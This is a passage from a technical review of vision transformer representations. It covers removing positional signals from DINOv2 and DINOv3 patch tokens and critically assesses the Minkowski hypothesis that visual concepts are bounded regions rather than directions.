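The nearest-neighbour test labels each patch using the 30 most similar patches in other, labelled images. Position can cause errors in this test, because any direction that makes tokens similar affects which patches count as neighbours. A trained linear layer can learn to ignore unhelpful directions, which may be why removing them made no difference to its results.

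Venkataramanan and colleagues call the gains from removing position substantial, which is too strong for improvements of 0.3 to 0.5 points. After only two rounds of RASA, the nearest-neighbour score on ADE20K was 34.5, lower than without RASA, so it is not very certain whether such small changes are gains or losses.

### A fixed basis from an image of noise

Position causes more problems in DINOv3. INSID3 is a segmentation method in which a user outlines an object in one image and the program finds the same kind of object in another by comparing DINOv3 tokens. Cuttano and colleagues noticed that patches on the left of the first image tended to match patches on the left of the second, regardless of what the patches showed.

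Their correction needs no training. They run an image of random noise through DINOv3 and apply a singular value decomposition to its output tokens, which gives perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the tokens' squared length lies along each. If the columns of $B$ are the first $s$ of these directions, the corrected token is

$$\tilde a = a - a\,B B^\top.$$

This is the same operation as in RASA, but the directions come from a noise image instead of a probe. Since noise contains no objects, the strongest directions in its features should mostly reflect position. The basis stays the same for all later images, so the correction adds only one matrix multiplication per image. A basis from five or ten simple images, including black, white and gradients, worked no better than one from a single noise image.

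On the COCO segmentation test, the correction raised INSID3's mIoU from 54.5% to 57.6%. Instead averaging the tokens from 12 flipped or distorted versions of each image, which should also blur position, gave 56.5% but required 12 passes through the model.

Cuttano and colleagues also tested matching directly on SPair-71k, a set of image pairs with corresponding points such as the left ear of two different cats. The score is the percentage of points whose match falls within a normalised distance of 0.2 from the right place:

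| Model | Original tokens | Corrected tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S | 59.8 | 62.6 |
| DINOv3-B | 59.8 | 66.4 |
| DINOv3-L | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| DINOv2 | 66.8 | 67.1 |

The correction brings DINOv3-B almost level with DINOv2, which hardly benefits from it, even though probes easily recover position from DINOv2 as well. Those high probe scores come from uniform images, noise and textures. In photographs of objects, content varies much more, and position can be too small a part of DINOv2's tokens to change which patches are most similar. A probe score therefore doesn't predict how much position will harm a matching method.

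INSID3's correction uses $s = 500$, so it removes far more directions than RASA does, and nearly half of the 1,024 dimensions in DINOv3-L. Position alone seems unlikely to take up so many. The decomposition also doesn't subtract the average token first, so one of the strongest directions is probably close to that average, which has nothing to do with location. Removing only the average would show how much of the gain comes from removing it rather than position.

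There is good evidence that position occupies some of DINOv3's strongest directions. Cuttano and colleagues reduced the original and corrected tokens to varying numbers of principal components and compared their matching scores at a tolerance of 0.1. With 32 components, the corrected tokens led by 7.8 points. The lead shrank to 2.8 points as the number of components grew, which we would expect if position had been taking up components that content could have used.

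The same operation can remove information other than position. *REBASE* (Mantha, Chacko and colleagues, 2026) takes the basis from the background of the outlined image, so that the grass behind one sheep doesn't match the grass behind another.

### Replacing the position signal

Instead of subtracting position at the end, Pawlowsky and colleagues changed how the model receives it. They removed DINOv2's position embeddings and put a distance penalty into every attention layer, a method known as ALiBi (Attention with Linear Biases). The weight that patch $i$ gives to patch $j$ becomes

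$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{8} - m\,\delta_{ij}\right),$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is the distance between the patches, scaled so that the longest distance is 1, and $m$ is fixed at 1. The penalty is mild. If two patches match a query equally well, one right beside it and the other as far away as possible, the distant patch still gets about 37% of the nearby patch's weight.

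Distances wrap around, as if the left edge of the image joined the right edge and the top joined the bottom. The border was one source of absolute position in RoPE models. With wrapping there is no border, and every patch has the same set of distances to the others, so a patch's position can't be inferred from the penalties.

The altered model then learned to reproduce the original DINOv2's output tokens on ordinary photographs. These targets still contained the ramps, except that the four most positional entries were set to zero. The model learned the content but left out most of the position because it had no easy way to compute it. The position probes' R² on microscope images fell from 0.86 to −0.06 for DINOv2, and the same procedure lowered it from 0.97 to −0.31 for DINOv3. Weak traces of position could remain, since the probes learn from only a few patches per image.

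Fine-tuning any damaged model might have removed the ramps, whatever the new encoding. To rule this out, Pawlowsky and colleagues repeated the procedure with fixed sine and cosine vectors, and the ramps came back. They also trained a version with no position signal. For each version, they trained a linear layer to segment Pascal VOC photographs, then tested it on the original images, on images shifted sideways or vertically with wrap-around, and on images turned upside down:

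| DINOv2-S version | Original (mIoU) | Shifted | Upside down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.762 | 0.760 | 0.476 |
| ALiBi | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.499 |
| No position signal | 0.757 | 0.757 | 0.482 |

Removing position cost almost nothing here. On ADE20K, all three versions scored between 0.235 and 0.240.

The ALiBi version did much better when there were few labels. In a test on microscope images of nickel alloys, a classifier using the tokens and standard image filters learned from short scribbles on five images, then labelled 17 others. After the first round of scribbles, it reached an mIoU of 0.57 with ALiBi tokens and 0.29 with the original ones. The gap narrowed as labels were added, and the best scores were 0.75 with ALiBi tokens and 0.69 with the originals. This fits the idea that a classifier with enough examples learns to ignore location.

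ALiBi has drawbacks that subtraction doesn't. It requires fine-tuning, and the table of distances raises the memory needed for a 1,500-pixel image from 240 to 765 megabytes. The model also performs worse on large objects. When Pawlowsky and colleagues enlarged a photograph of a dog to 1,246 pixels, the original tokens still grouped the head, while the ALiBi tokens followed local colour and texture. The version without any position signal did worse, and it also failed to distinguish a cat's white shoulder from a white background. Letting each attention head learn its own $m$ brought back some of the ramps.

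### Are position and content entangled?

RASA removed up to 16 position directions from Franca's features, and the accuracy of a trained linear layer stayed the same to one decimal place. If content shared many directions with position, removing them should have damaged the content, as it damaged the fur in the worked example. Most of the content needed for segmentation must therefore be readable from the remaining directions. Fel and colleagues also found that DINOv2's token maps stay smooth after position is removed, which supports the same conclusion.

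INSID3 removed many more directions, but its results are weaker evidence about whether position and content are separable. Even removing 500 random directions out of 1,024 would typically change the cosine similarity of two tokens by only about 0.03. Content that spreads over many dimensions would survive this removal whether or not it shared directions with position. The improvement in matching is more informative than the survival of content, because we would not expect removing random directions to improve matching. Neither test shows that all positional information is gone. Subtraction removes only what lies along the chosen directions, so it can miss interactions between position and content, as when a model encodes the row for fur but not for sky.

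A drop in accuracy would also be ambiguous, because the subtraction might have removed content that shared directions with position, or location itself might have been a useful clue. Comparing the drop across classes could help distinguish these explanations. Losing a useful clue should mainly hurt classes with a typical place in the image, such as sky and floor, while losing content that shared directions with position could hurt any class. The comparison should also include removing a random set of directions that accounts for as much variance as the positional set.

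Knowing location helps on some datasets. Cuttano and colleagues give the example of sky, which is usually at the top of a photograph, and Pawlowsky and colleagues mention layered materials and cameras in a fixed position. Location is also related to content in the texture photographs, but more weakly. A probe still reached an R² of 0.26 on them with ALiBi tokens, probably because some of the photographs have real gradients in colour, contrast or depth.

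Absolute location seems to help very little on Pascal VOC. Shifting the images lowered the unchanged DINOv2's score by only 0.002. Turning them upside down lowered it far more, but the version without a position signal lost about as much, so most of the loss must come from the unfamiliar appearance of upside-down patches. ImageNet classifiers lost 24 to 31 points when Mannes and colleagues gave patches each other's positions, but that edit scrambled the arrangement of an object's parts, which a model can encode without encoding where the whole object is.

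When Cuttano and colleagues applied their correction to GF-SAM, another segmentation method, using DINOv3 tokens, mIoU on chest X-rays rose from 56.1% to 60.0%, the largest gain among nine datasets. This is surprising because the lungs are in nearly the same place in every image, so position should help. One possible reason for the gain is that averaging over the outlined region gives a position midway between the two lungs, where there is no lung.

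Location can be informative in a dataset but unhelpful when it is mixed into the similarity between tokens. INSID3 uses tokens corrected for position to compare different images but keeps the original tokens for grouping patches within an image, because nearby patches often belong together. For tasks where location matters, Pawlowsky and colleagues suggest starting from tokens without position and adding the coordinates as separate inputs, so that a classifier can weigh them independently of content.

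## Are visual concepts directions or bounded regions?

Within a single photograph, DINOv2's patch tokens change gradually from one patch to the next. When Fel and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA) to colour the patches of one image at a time, the colours blended smoothly across an animal's body and changed at its outline. A few components account for most of the variation, so the tokens of one image occupy a small, connected part of their 768-dimensional space.

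Stored position seems to explain only a small part of this smoothness, since the position directions match only about the third to fifth components. When Fel and colleagues removed the position directions from the tokens of a rabbit photograph, the map still looked smooth. They also computed one set of components for five photographs of snow leopards. The leopards lined up across the photographs despite differences in pose and lighting, so the components don't just describe contrasts within one image.

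One proposal is that tokens lie between a small number of landmark vectors. If "rabbit" is a landmark, a token becomes more rabbit-like by moving closer to it, and can't go past it. Under the linear representation hypothesis, "rabbit" is instead a direction, and the geometry doesn't limit how far a token can move along it.

Smooth maps don't require landmarks, however. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that objects and textures extend over many adjacent patches, and shows that this makes a frozen vision transformer's activations dependent across patches. A "fur" direction whose strength rises gradually across a rabbit's back would also give a smooth map. PCA favours such patterns because its leading components capture variation shared by many patches, while variation specific to single patches falls into the later ones.

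Fel and colleagues also point to DINOv2's training. Two small networks attached to the model each compare its tokens with 128,000 learned prototypes, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. But these networks first convert each token to a vector of 256 numbers, and the weights measure only how well that vector matches each prototype. We can't conclude from them that the token is a mixture of prototypes, just as we wouldn't conclude that an ordinary classifier's input is a mixture of classes because its output weights sum to one.

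### From landmarks to sums of regions

The Minkowski representation hypothesis is a more precise version of this idea. It assumes a large set of landmarks divided into $G$ groups. One group might contain kinds of animal, another positions in the image, and a third distances from the camera.

A convex mixture of landmarks is an average whose weights are never negative and sum to 1. The convex mixtures of one group fill a polytope, a region with flat sides and landmarks at its corners. A token is the sum of one mixture from each of a few groups:

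$$a = \sum_{i \in S} w_i L_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1, \qquad |S| \ll G.$$

$L_i$ is a table with the landmarks of group $i$ as its rows, $w_i$ contains their weights, and $S$ is the set of active groups. The Minkowski sum of two regions is the set of all vectors formed by adding a point from one to a point from the other. According to the hypothesis, the tokens of a layer fill the Minkowski sum of the polytopes. The conference version adds that landmarks of the same group should tend to be active together, which would appear as blocks in a table of co-activations.

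The view that concepts are bounded regions draws partly on Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces, in which concepts are convex regions. For example, if two shades both count as red, so does every shade between them.

Taken literally, the definition includes too much. The sum of all $G$ polytopes contains points that need a contribution from every group, but each token is supposed to use only a few. Fel and colleagues partly address this by allowing different inputs to select different groups. This looser definition, under which the set of tokens is a union of many smaller sums, is more plausible.

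The hypothesis is also closer to the linear one than the contrast between directions and regions suggests. A feature whose strength runs from 0 to some maximum traces a line segment, which is a polytope with two landmarks, one of them at zero. Every feature in a real network has some maximum strength, so an ordinary sparse sum of directions already fits the formula. The hypothesis adds something new only if some groups have more than two landmarks, those landmarks are shared across images, and their weights add up to a fixed total.

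### Why attention suggests this geometry

Each attention head outputs a convex mixture of value vectors. The softmax weights are positive and sum to one, so the output lies in the convex hull of those vectors, which is a polytope. A learned matrix then maps the output into the residual stream, which moves the polytope's corners but keeps the mixture weights the same. The attention step adds the heads' outputs together, so its result lies in the Minkowski sum of their polytopes.

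If a head attends strongly to one token, its output lies near a corner of the polytope. For example, if one token's score is at least 10 higher than each of the other 260, the others together get at most $260\,e^{-10} \approx 0.012$ of the weight. The output is then within about 1% of the polytope's width from that token's value vector.

Fel and colleagues also prove that a head can reach every point of its polytope, assuming that for any set of attention weights, some query produces it. This assumption fails in DINOv2-B, where a query has only 64 numbers with which to set 261 weights. The head might still reach the whole polytope, because different weights can give the same output, but the proof doesn't show that it does.

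### One token, two explanations

Take a head whose value vectors are "cat" at (0, 0), "rabbit" at (1, 0) and "dog" at (0, 1), so its outputs fill a triangle. A second head has "near" at (0, 0) and "far" at (2, 0), so its outputs fill a line segment. Their Minkowski sum is a region with corners at (0, 0), (3, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 1). These two sets of weights produce the same point in it:

| Cat, rabbit, dog | Animal part | Near, far | Distance part | Sum |
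|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.5, 0.5 | (1, 0) | (1.5, 0.3) |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.3, 0.7 | (1.4, 0) | (1.5, 0.3) |

The first row describes something fairly rabbit-like at a middle distance, and the second describes something mostly cat-like and further away. We can't tell from the sum which is right. The weight of "dog" is 0.3 in both rows because only the first head can change the second coordinate. The corner (3, 0) has only one explanation, "rabbit" and "far". The sum is ambiguous where the two groups can move the token in the same direction. If distance had a separate third coordinate, every sum would have exactly one explanation.

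We knew the landmarks in this example, but an interpreter who has only tokens must also find them. Different shapes can produce the same region. For example, the Minkowski sum stays the same if we shorten the segment to run from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and stretch the triangle into a four-sided region with corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1).

Fel and colleagues prove that this is a general problem by measuring how far a region extends in each direction. When regions are added, these distances add too, and a total can be split into parts in many ways. The proof has a small gap, because not every such split corresponds to actual regions. A triangle, for instance, can only be split into smaller copies of itself. The conclusion still holds, because two half-size copies are already a different decomposition from one full-size triangle.

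In a Base model, a 768 × 768 matrix maps the joined outputs of a block's twelve heads into the residual stream. If that matrix is invertible, we can recover each head's output from the output of that attention step. We can't do this from the final token, because it adds together the contributions of 144 heads, or 9,216 numbers, in only 768 dimensions, along with the contributions of the MLPs. Even a single head's 64 output numbers don't determine its 261 attention weights.

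Fel and colleagues therefore suggest using attention weights and activations from earlier layers, which researchers can record during the forward pass instead of inferring. These would determine what each head contributed, but wouldn't by themselves turn the value vectors into a fixed set of concepts.

### Three signals in DINOv2's tokens

The empirical support comes from ImageNet tokens in the last layer of DINOv2-B. Fel and colleagues call it "compatible evidence, not proof".

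They first drew straight lines between pairs of tokens, and these lines quickly moved away from all other tokens. They then linked every token to its nearest neighbours and followed the shortest chain of links between each pair, which stayed close to real tokens throughout. They compared these chains to walks along the faces of polytopes.

A chain that runs from token to token can hardly stray far from the tokens, so only the straight lines are informative, and they don't favour the Minkowski hypothesis over the linear one. A Minkowski sum of polytopes is convex, so it contains the whole line between any two of its points. If tokens filled such a region densely, straight lines between them would stay close to other tokens. The looser version, with a union of sums, allows gaps, but so does the linear hypothesis. For example, if two tokens each have eight active atoms and share none, their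 midpoint has sixteen at half strength, and real tokens may never look like that.

The next comparison used archetypal analysis, a method from the 1990s that fits landmarks to data. With the tokens of one image as the rows of $X$, it looks for

$$L = BX, \qquad X \approx WL,$$

where every row of $B$ and $W$ has non-negative entries that sum to 1. Each landmark is thus an average of tokens, and each token is approximately an average of landmarks. This is the hypothesis with only one group. With about ten landmarks per image, archetypal analysis reconstructed the tokens as well as a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or better, despite its stricter rules.

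But archetypal analysis gets ten new landmarks for each image, while an SAE has to describe all images with one dictionary. Ten landmarks span at most nine dimensions around their average, so PCA with nine components per image would always do at least as well in squared error. The result confirms that the tokens of one image occupy few dimensions, which the PCA maps had already suggested. It doesn't show that the tokens fill a region with corners, or that "rabbit" is the same corner in two photographs.

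A stricter test would be to learn grouped landmarks from one set of images and use them to reconstruct tokens from others. The distance-based autoencoder SpaDE meets some of the requirements for this test, because all images share its dictionary and its strengths sum to 1, but it has only one group.

The last signal is that landmarks from archetypal analysis form clusters that tend to be active together. Fel and colleagues interpret these clusters as the groups in their hypothesis. This interpretation is doubtful, because more weight on one landmark in a group leaves less for the others. Suppose every token combines one of three animals with one of three distances, and all nine combinations are equally common. "Rabbit" and "cat" are then never active together, while "rabbit" and "far" are active together in a ninth of the tokens. Landmarks are active together only when they belong to different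 groups, which is the opposite of the predicted pattern. The predicted clusters would appear if tokens mixed several landmarks of a group and different groups were active on different tokens, but different kinds of scene could also produce clusters.

The choice of method also matters here. Fel and colleagues found no clear blocks of co-active atoms in the SAE's codes for the same model. They compared the co-activation table with random and shuffled versions. The same controls would help with the landmarks, since sorting a table by cluster makes even weak patterns look like blocks.

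### Does the argument reach the final tokens?

Attention mixes the value vectors of each image separately, so the landmarks, and the polytope they define, change from image to image. The hypothesis requires fixed landmarks, which would exist only if the value vectors of all images were close to mixtures of a limited set of points. The formula for attention doesn't guarantee this, so the network would have to learn it.

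The derivation holds for any transformer, including a language model or a network with random weights. It also holds for a model that satisfies the linear hypothesis perfectly, because if every value vector is a weighted sum of feature directions, so is every average of value vectors. So although the derivation is correct, it can't help us choose between the two hypotheses.

Attention also supplies only part of each token. The blocks add 24 vectors to a patch's embedding, and half of them come from MLPs. An MLP adds up the output vectors of 3,072 neurons, each multiplied by that neuron's activation, and the activations need not sum to one. We could treat each neuron as a group with two landmarks, its lowest and highest contribution. The token would then fit the hypothesis again, but only because any direction with a bounded coefficient can be described this way.

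Layer normalisation raises another difficulty. The appendix shows that linear maps and added constants preserve convex mixtures, but layer normalisation is not strictly of this kind, as the appendix acknowledges, because it rescales each token by a factor that depends on the token. The appendix's justification is that many normalisation steps become linear maps plus constants once the mean and variance are fixed. Batch normalisation meets this condition after training because it uses stored averages, but layer normalisation does not, because it always computes a new mean and variance for each token.

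In a simplified example, scaling vectors to length 1 turns a flat side into a curved one. The midpoint of (4, 0) and (0, 2) is (2, 1). After scaling, the endpoints are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the midpoint has moved to about (0.89, 0.45), which is off the straight line between them.

The hypothesis can't hold exactly for tokens taken after the final layer normalisation. Before the learned scaling, these tokens all have the same length, so they lie on a sphere, which the scaling turns into an ellipsoid. Neither surface contains a straight line segment, but every polytope with more than one corner does. The tokens therefore can't fill a sum of polytopes, though they could approximate one within a small area of the surface. Each token could still be a sum of a few mixtures, which is a weaker claim.

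Fel and colleagues call their proposal a working hypothesis and don't claim that it contradicts the linear hypothesis. They limit their evidence to DINOv2-B and list predictions for others to test, such as a separate block of landmarks for each attention head. Chiaburu and colleagues argue that meeting the linear hypothesis's three mathematical conditions doesn't guarantee that people can understand the atoms, and landmarks don't guarantee this either.

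### Curved surfaces instead of filled regions

Two papers from 2026, which share several authors with the original proposal, keep the idea of adding a few parts but drop the requirement that each part be convex. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe an activation as

$$a = \sum_{i \in S} m_i, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i,$$

where each $\mathcal{M}_i$ is a manifold, here a smooth and possibly curved surface with few dimensions. A colour, for example, might be a point on a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it and lightness running up the side. If every surface is a straight ray from the origin, this reduces to the linear hypothesis.

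Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways an SAE can represent such a surface. It can capture the surface with a small set of atoms that span the space around it and are all available for every point, or it can tile the surface with atoms that each cover one stretch. On artificial data with 128 dimensions and known surfaces, an SAE with 512 atoms captured the surfaces best with about four active atoms. With fewer active atoms, unrelated surfaces shared atoms, and with many more, redundant atoms fired for each point.

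This could explain why retraining an SAE gives different atoms. A circle can be cut into twelve slices from any starting point with equally good results. Bhalla and colleagues prove that an ideal sparse decoder captures a surface lying in $k$ dimensions if, among other conditions, the dictionary's coherence is below $1/(2k-1)$. For three dimensions the limit is 0.2, so the guarantee does not cover an archetypal SAE on DINOv2 whose coherence was measured at 0.97.

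The evidence for curved surfaces in their paper comes mainly from a language model. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) looked for such surfaces in vision models using block-sparse featurizers, which replace each atom of an SAE with a block of $b$ directions. Block $g$ contributes $z_g D_g$, where $D_g$ contains the block's directions and $z_g$ contains $b$ numbers, which can be negative. Only the $k$ blocks with the longest $z_g$ stay active. The length of $z_g$ shows how strongly a concept is present, and its individual numbers show which variant of the concept it is.

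The first test used artificial sums of circles, spheres and other known shapes. Three versions of the block method recovered between 93% and 97% of the variance of each part, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. A method that treats each data point as a convex mixture of components recovered only 38%, because convex mixtures can't represent sums like these. If "rabbit" is (1, 0) and "brown" is (0, 1), a brown rabbit is their sum, (1, 1), but the coordinates of any convex mixture of the two add up to 1. When the same components could add freely, the score rose to 88%.

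This makes archetypal analysis a poor test of the Minkowski hypothesis, but it isn't an objection to the hypothesis itself, which also adds its groups together. With a single group, archetypal analysis can reconstruct brown rabbits only by having a landmark near "brown rabbit", and its landmarks then don't correspond to separate concepts.

Fel and colleagues compared blocks of directions with single directions on DINOv3 by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit a token with a given accuracy. They required descriptions to keep 80% of the variance, because classification and segmentation were barely worse at that level, though depth estimation needed about 90%. Blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity they tried, and blocks of two to four directions were usually best.

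Much of the saving comes from using fewer bits to identify the active parts. Picking 24 of 32,000 separate atoms takes about 280 bits. Picking 6 of 8,000 blocks, with four directions in each, takes about 68 bits and makes the same number of directions available. Encoding the coefficients inside the blocks takes extra bits, which the reported totals include.

Blocks with room for 16 dimensions had an average stable rank of only about three, although some may also use weaker directions, which hardly affect stable rank. A block could also hold two or three ordinary features that often occur together, such as ears and fur, and then its three dimensions wouldn't belong to one concept.

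Individual blocks look more convincing. One covers a gradual range from cabbage leaves to cauliflower florets. Another responds to rabbit faces, with eyes and nose in different regions of the block. When the experimenters rendered twelve 3D models under a moving sun, the strength of a lighting-related block followed the brightness of the scene. In the convolutional network InceptionV1, a single block covered curves at every angle, whereas individual neurons and SAE atoms each covered a narrow range. The curve features in the early layers of a supervised ViT, each tuned to one angle, might be parts of a similar circle of angles.

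These results support the view that some visual concepts need more than one direction. They don't show that concepts are bounded or convex, because a block is a flat subspace that extends without limit, and any shape can lie inside it.

### What happens when a token is pushed?

Steering means changing an activation to strengthen a concept. With a direction, the usual edit is

$$a' = a + \alpha D_i,$$

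and the readout of the concept, $D_i \cdot a'$, grows by $\alpha$ however large $\alpha$ is. With a landmark $\ell$, the edit moves the relevant part $p$ of the token towards it:

$$a' = a + t\,(\ell - p), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

The effect should stop growing at $t = 1$, because the part has reached the landmark. Fel and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a sketch in which a push along a direction approaches the landmark and then overshoots it.

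In the earlier example, moving the token (1.5, 0.3) along the rabbit direction, (1, 0), takes it out of the region once $\alpha$ exceeds 1.2, to points that no choice of weights can produce. Steering towards the rabbit landmark keeps the token inside the region, but where it ends up depends on how we split the token into parts. The edited token is (2, 0) if the animal part is (0.5, 0.3), but (2.4, 0) if the animal part is (0.1, 0.3). We therefore can't carry out the edit that follows from the hypothesis without knowing the parts.

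Fel and colleagues suggest that bounded regions could explain why steering with SAE atoms often stops helping, or does harm, when the push is too strong. Normalisation could have the same effect even if every concept were a direction. If we add a vector of length 100 at right angles to a token of length 10 and then scale the result back to length 10, the original content keeps about a tenth of its strength. The new feature's length can't exceed 10, so a stronger push adds little to it but further weakens the original content.

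Competition between landmarks would be a better test. If "rabbit" and "cat" belong to the same group, moving a token towards "rabbit" must reduce the weight on "cat" or another animal, without changing distance. If they are nearly orthogonal directions, adding "rabbit" should leave the "cat" readout almost unchanged. Researchers could test these predictions with small edits in an earlier layer, to minimise distortion from normalisation.

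Steering could also help distinguish filled regions from curved surfaces. In the language model Llama 3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues moved activations step by step between the average vectors for concepts such as Wednesday and Thursday, and the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. But neighbouring days are a weak test, because the points between them may be close to the curve as well as inside the filled region. If the seven days lie evenly on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between Wednesday and Thursday is 0.90 from the centre, while the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is only 0.22 from it. Under the Minkowski hypothesis, the Monday–Thursday midpoint is a valid mixture of the two days, but if the concept is a curved surface, that point is far from anything the model normally represents. One could run the same test in a vision model on opposite lighting directions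 or on curves at opposite angles.
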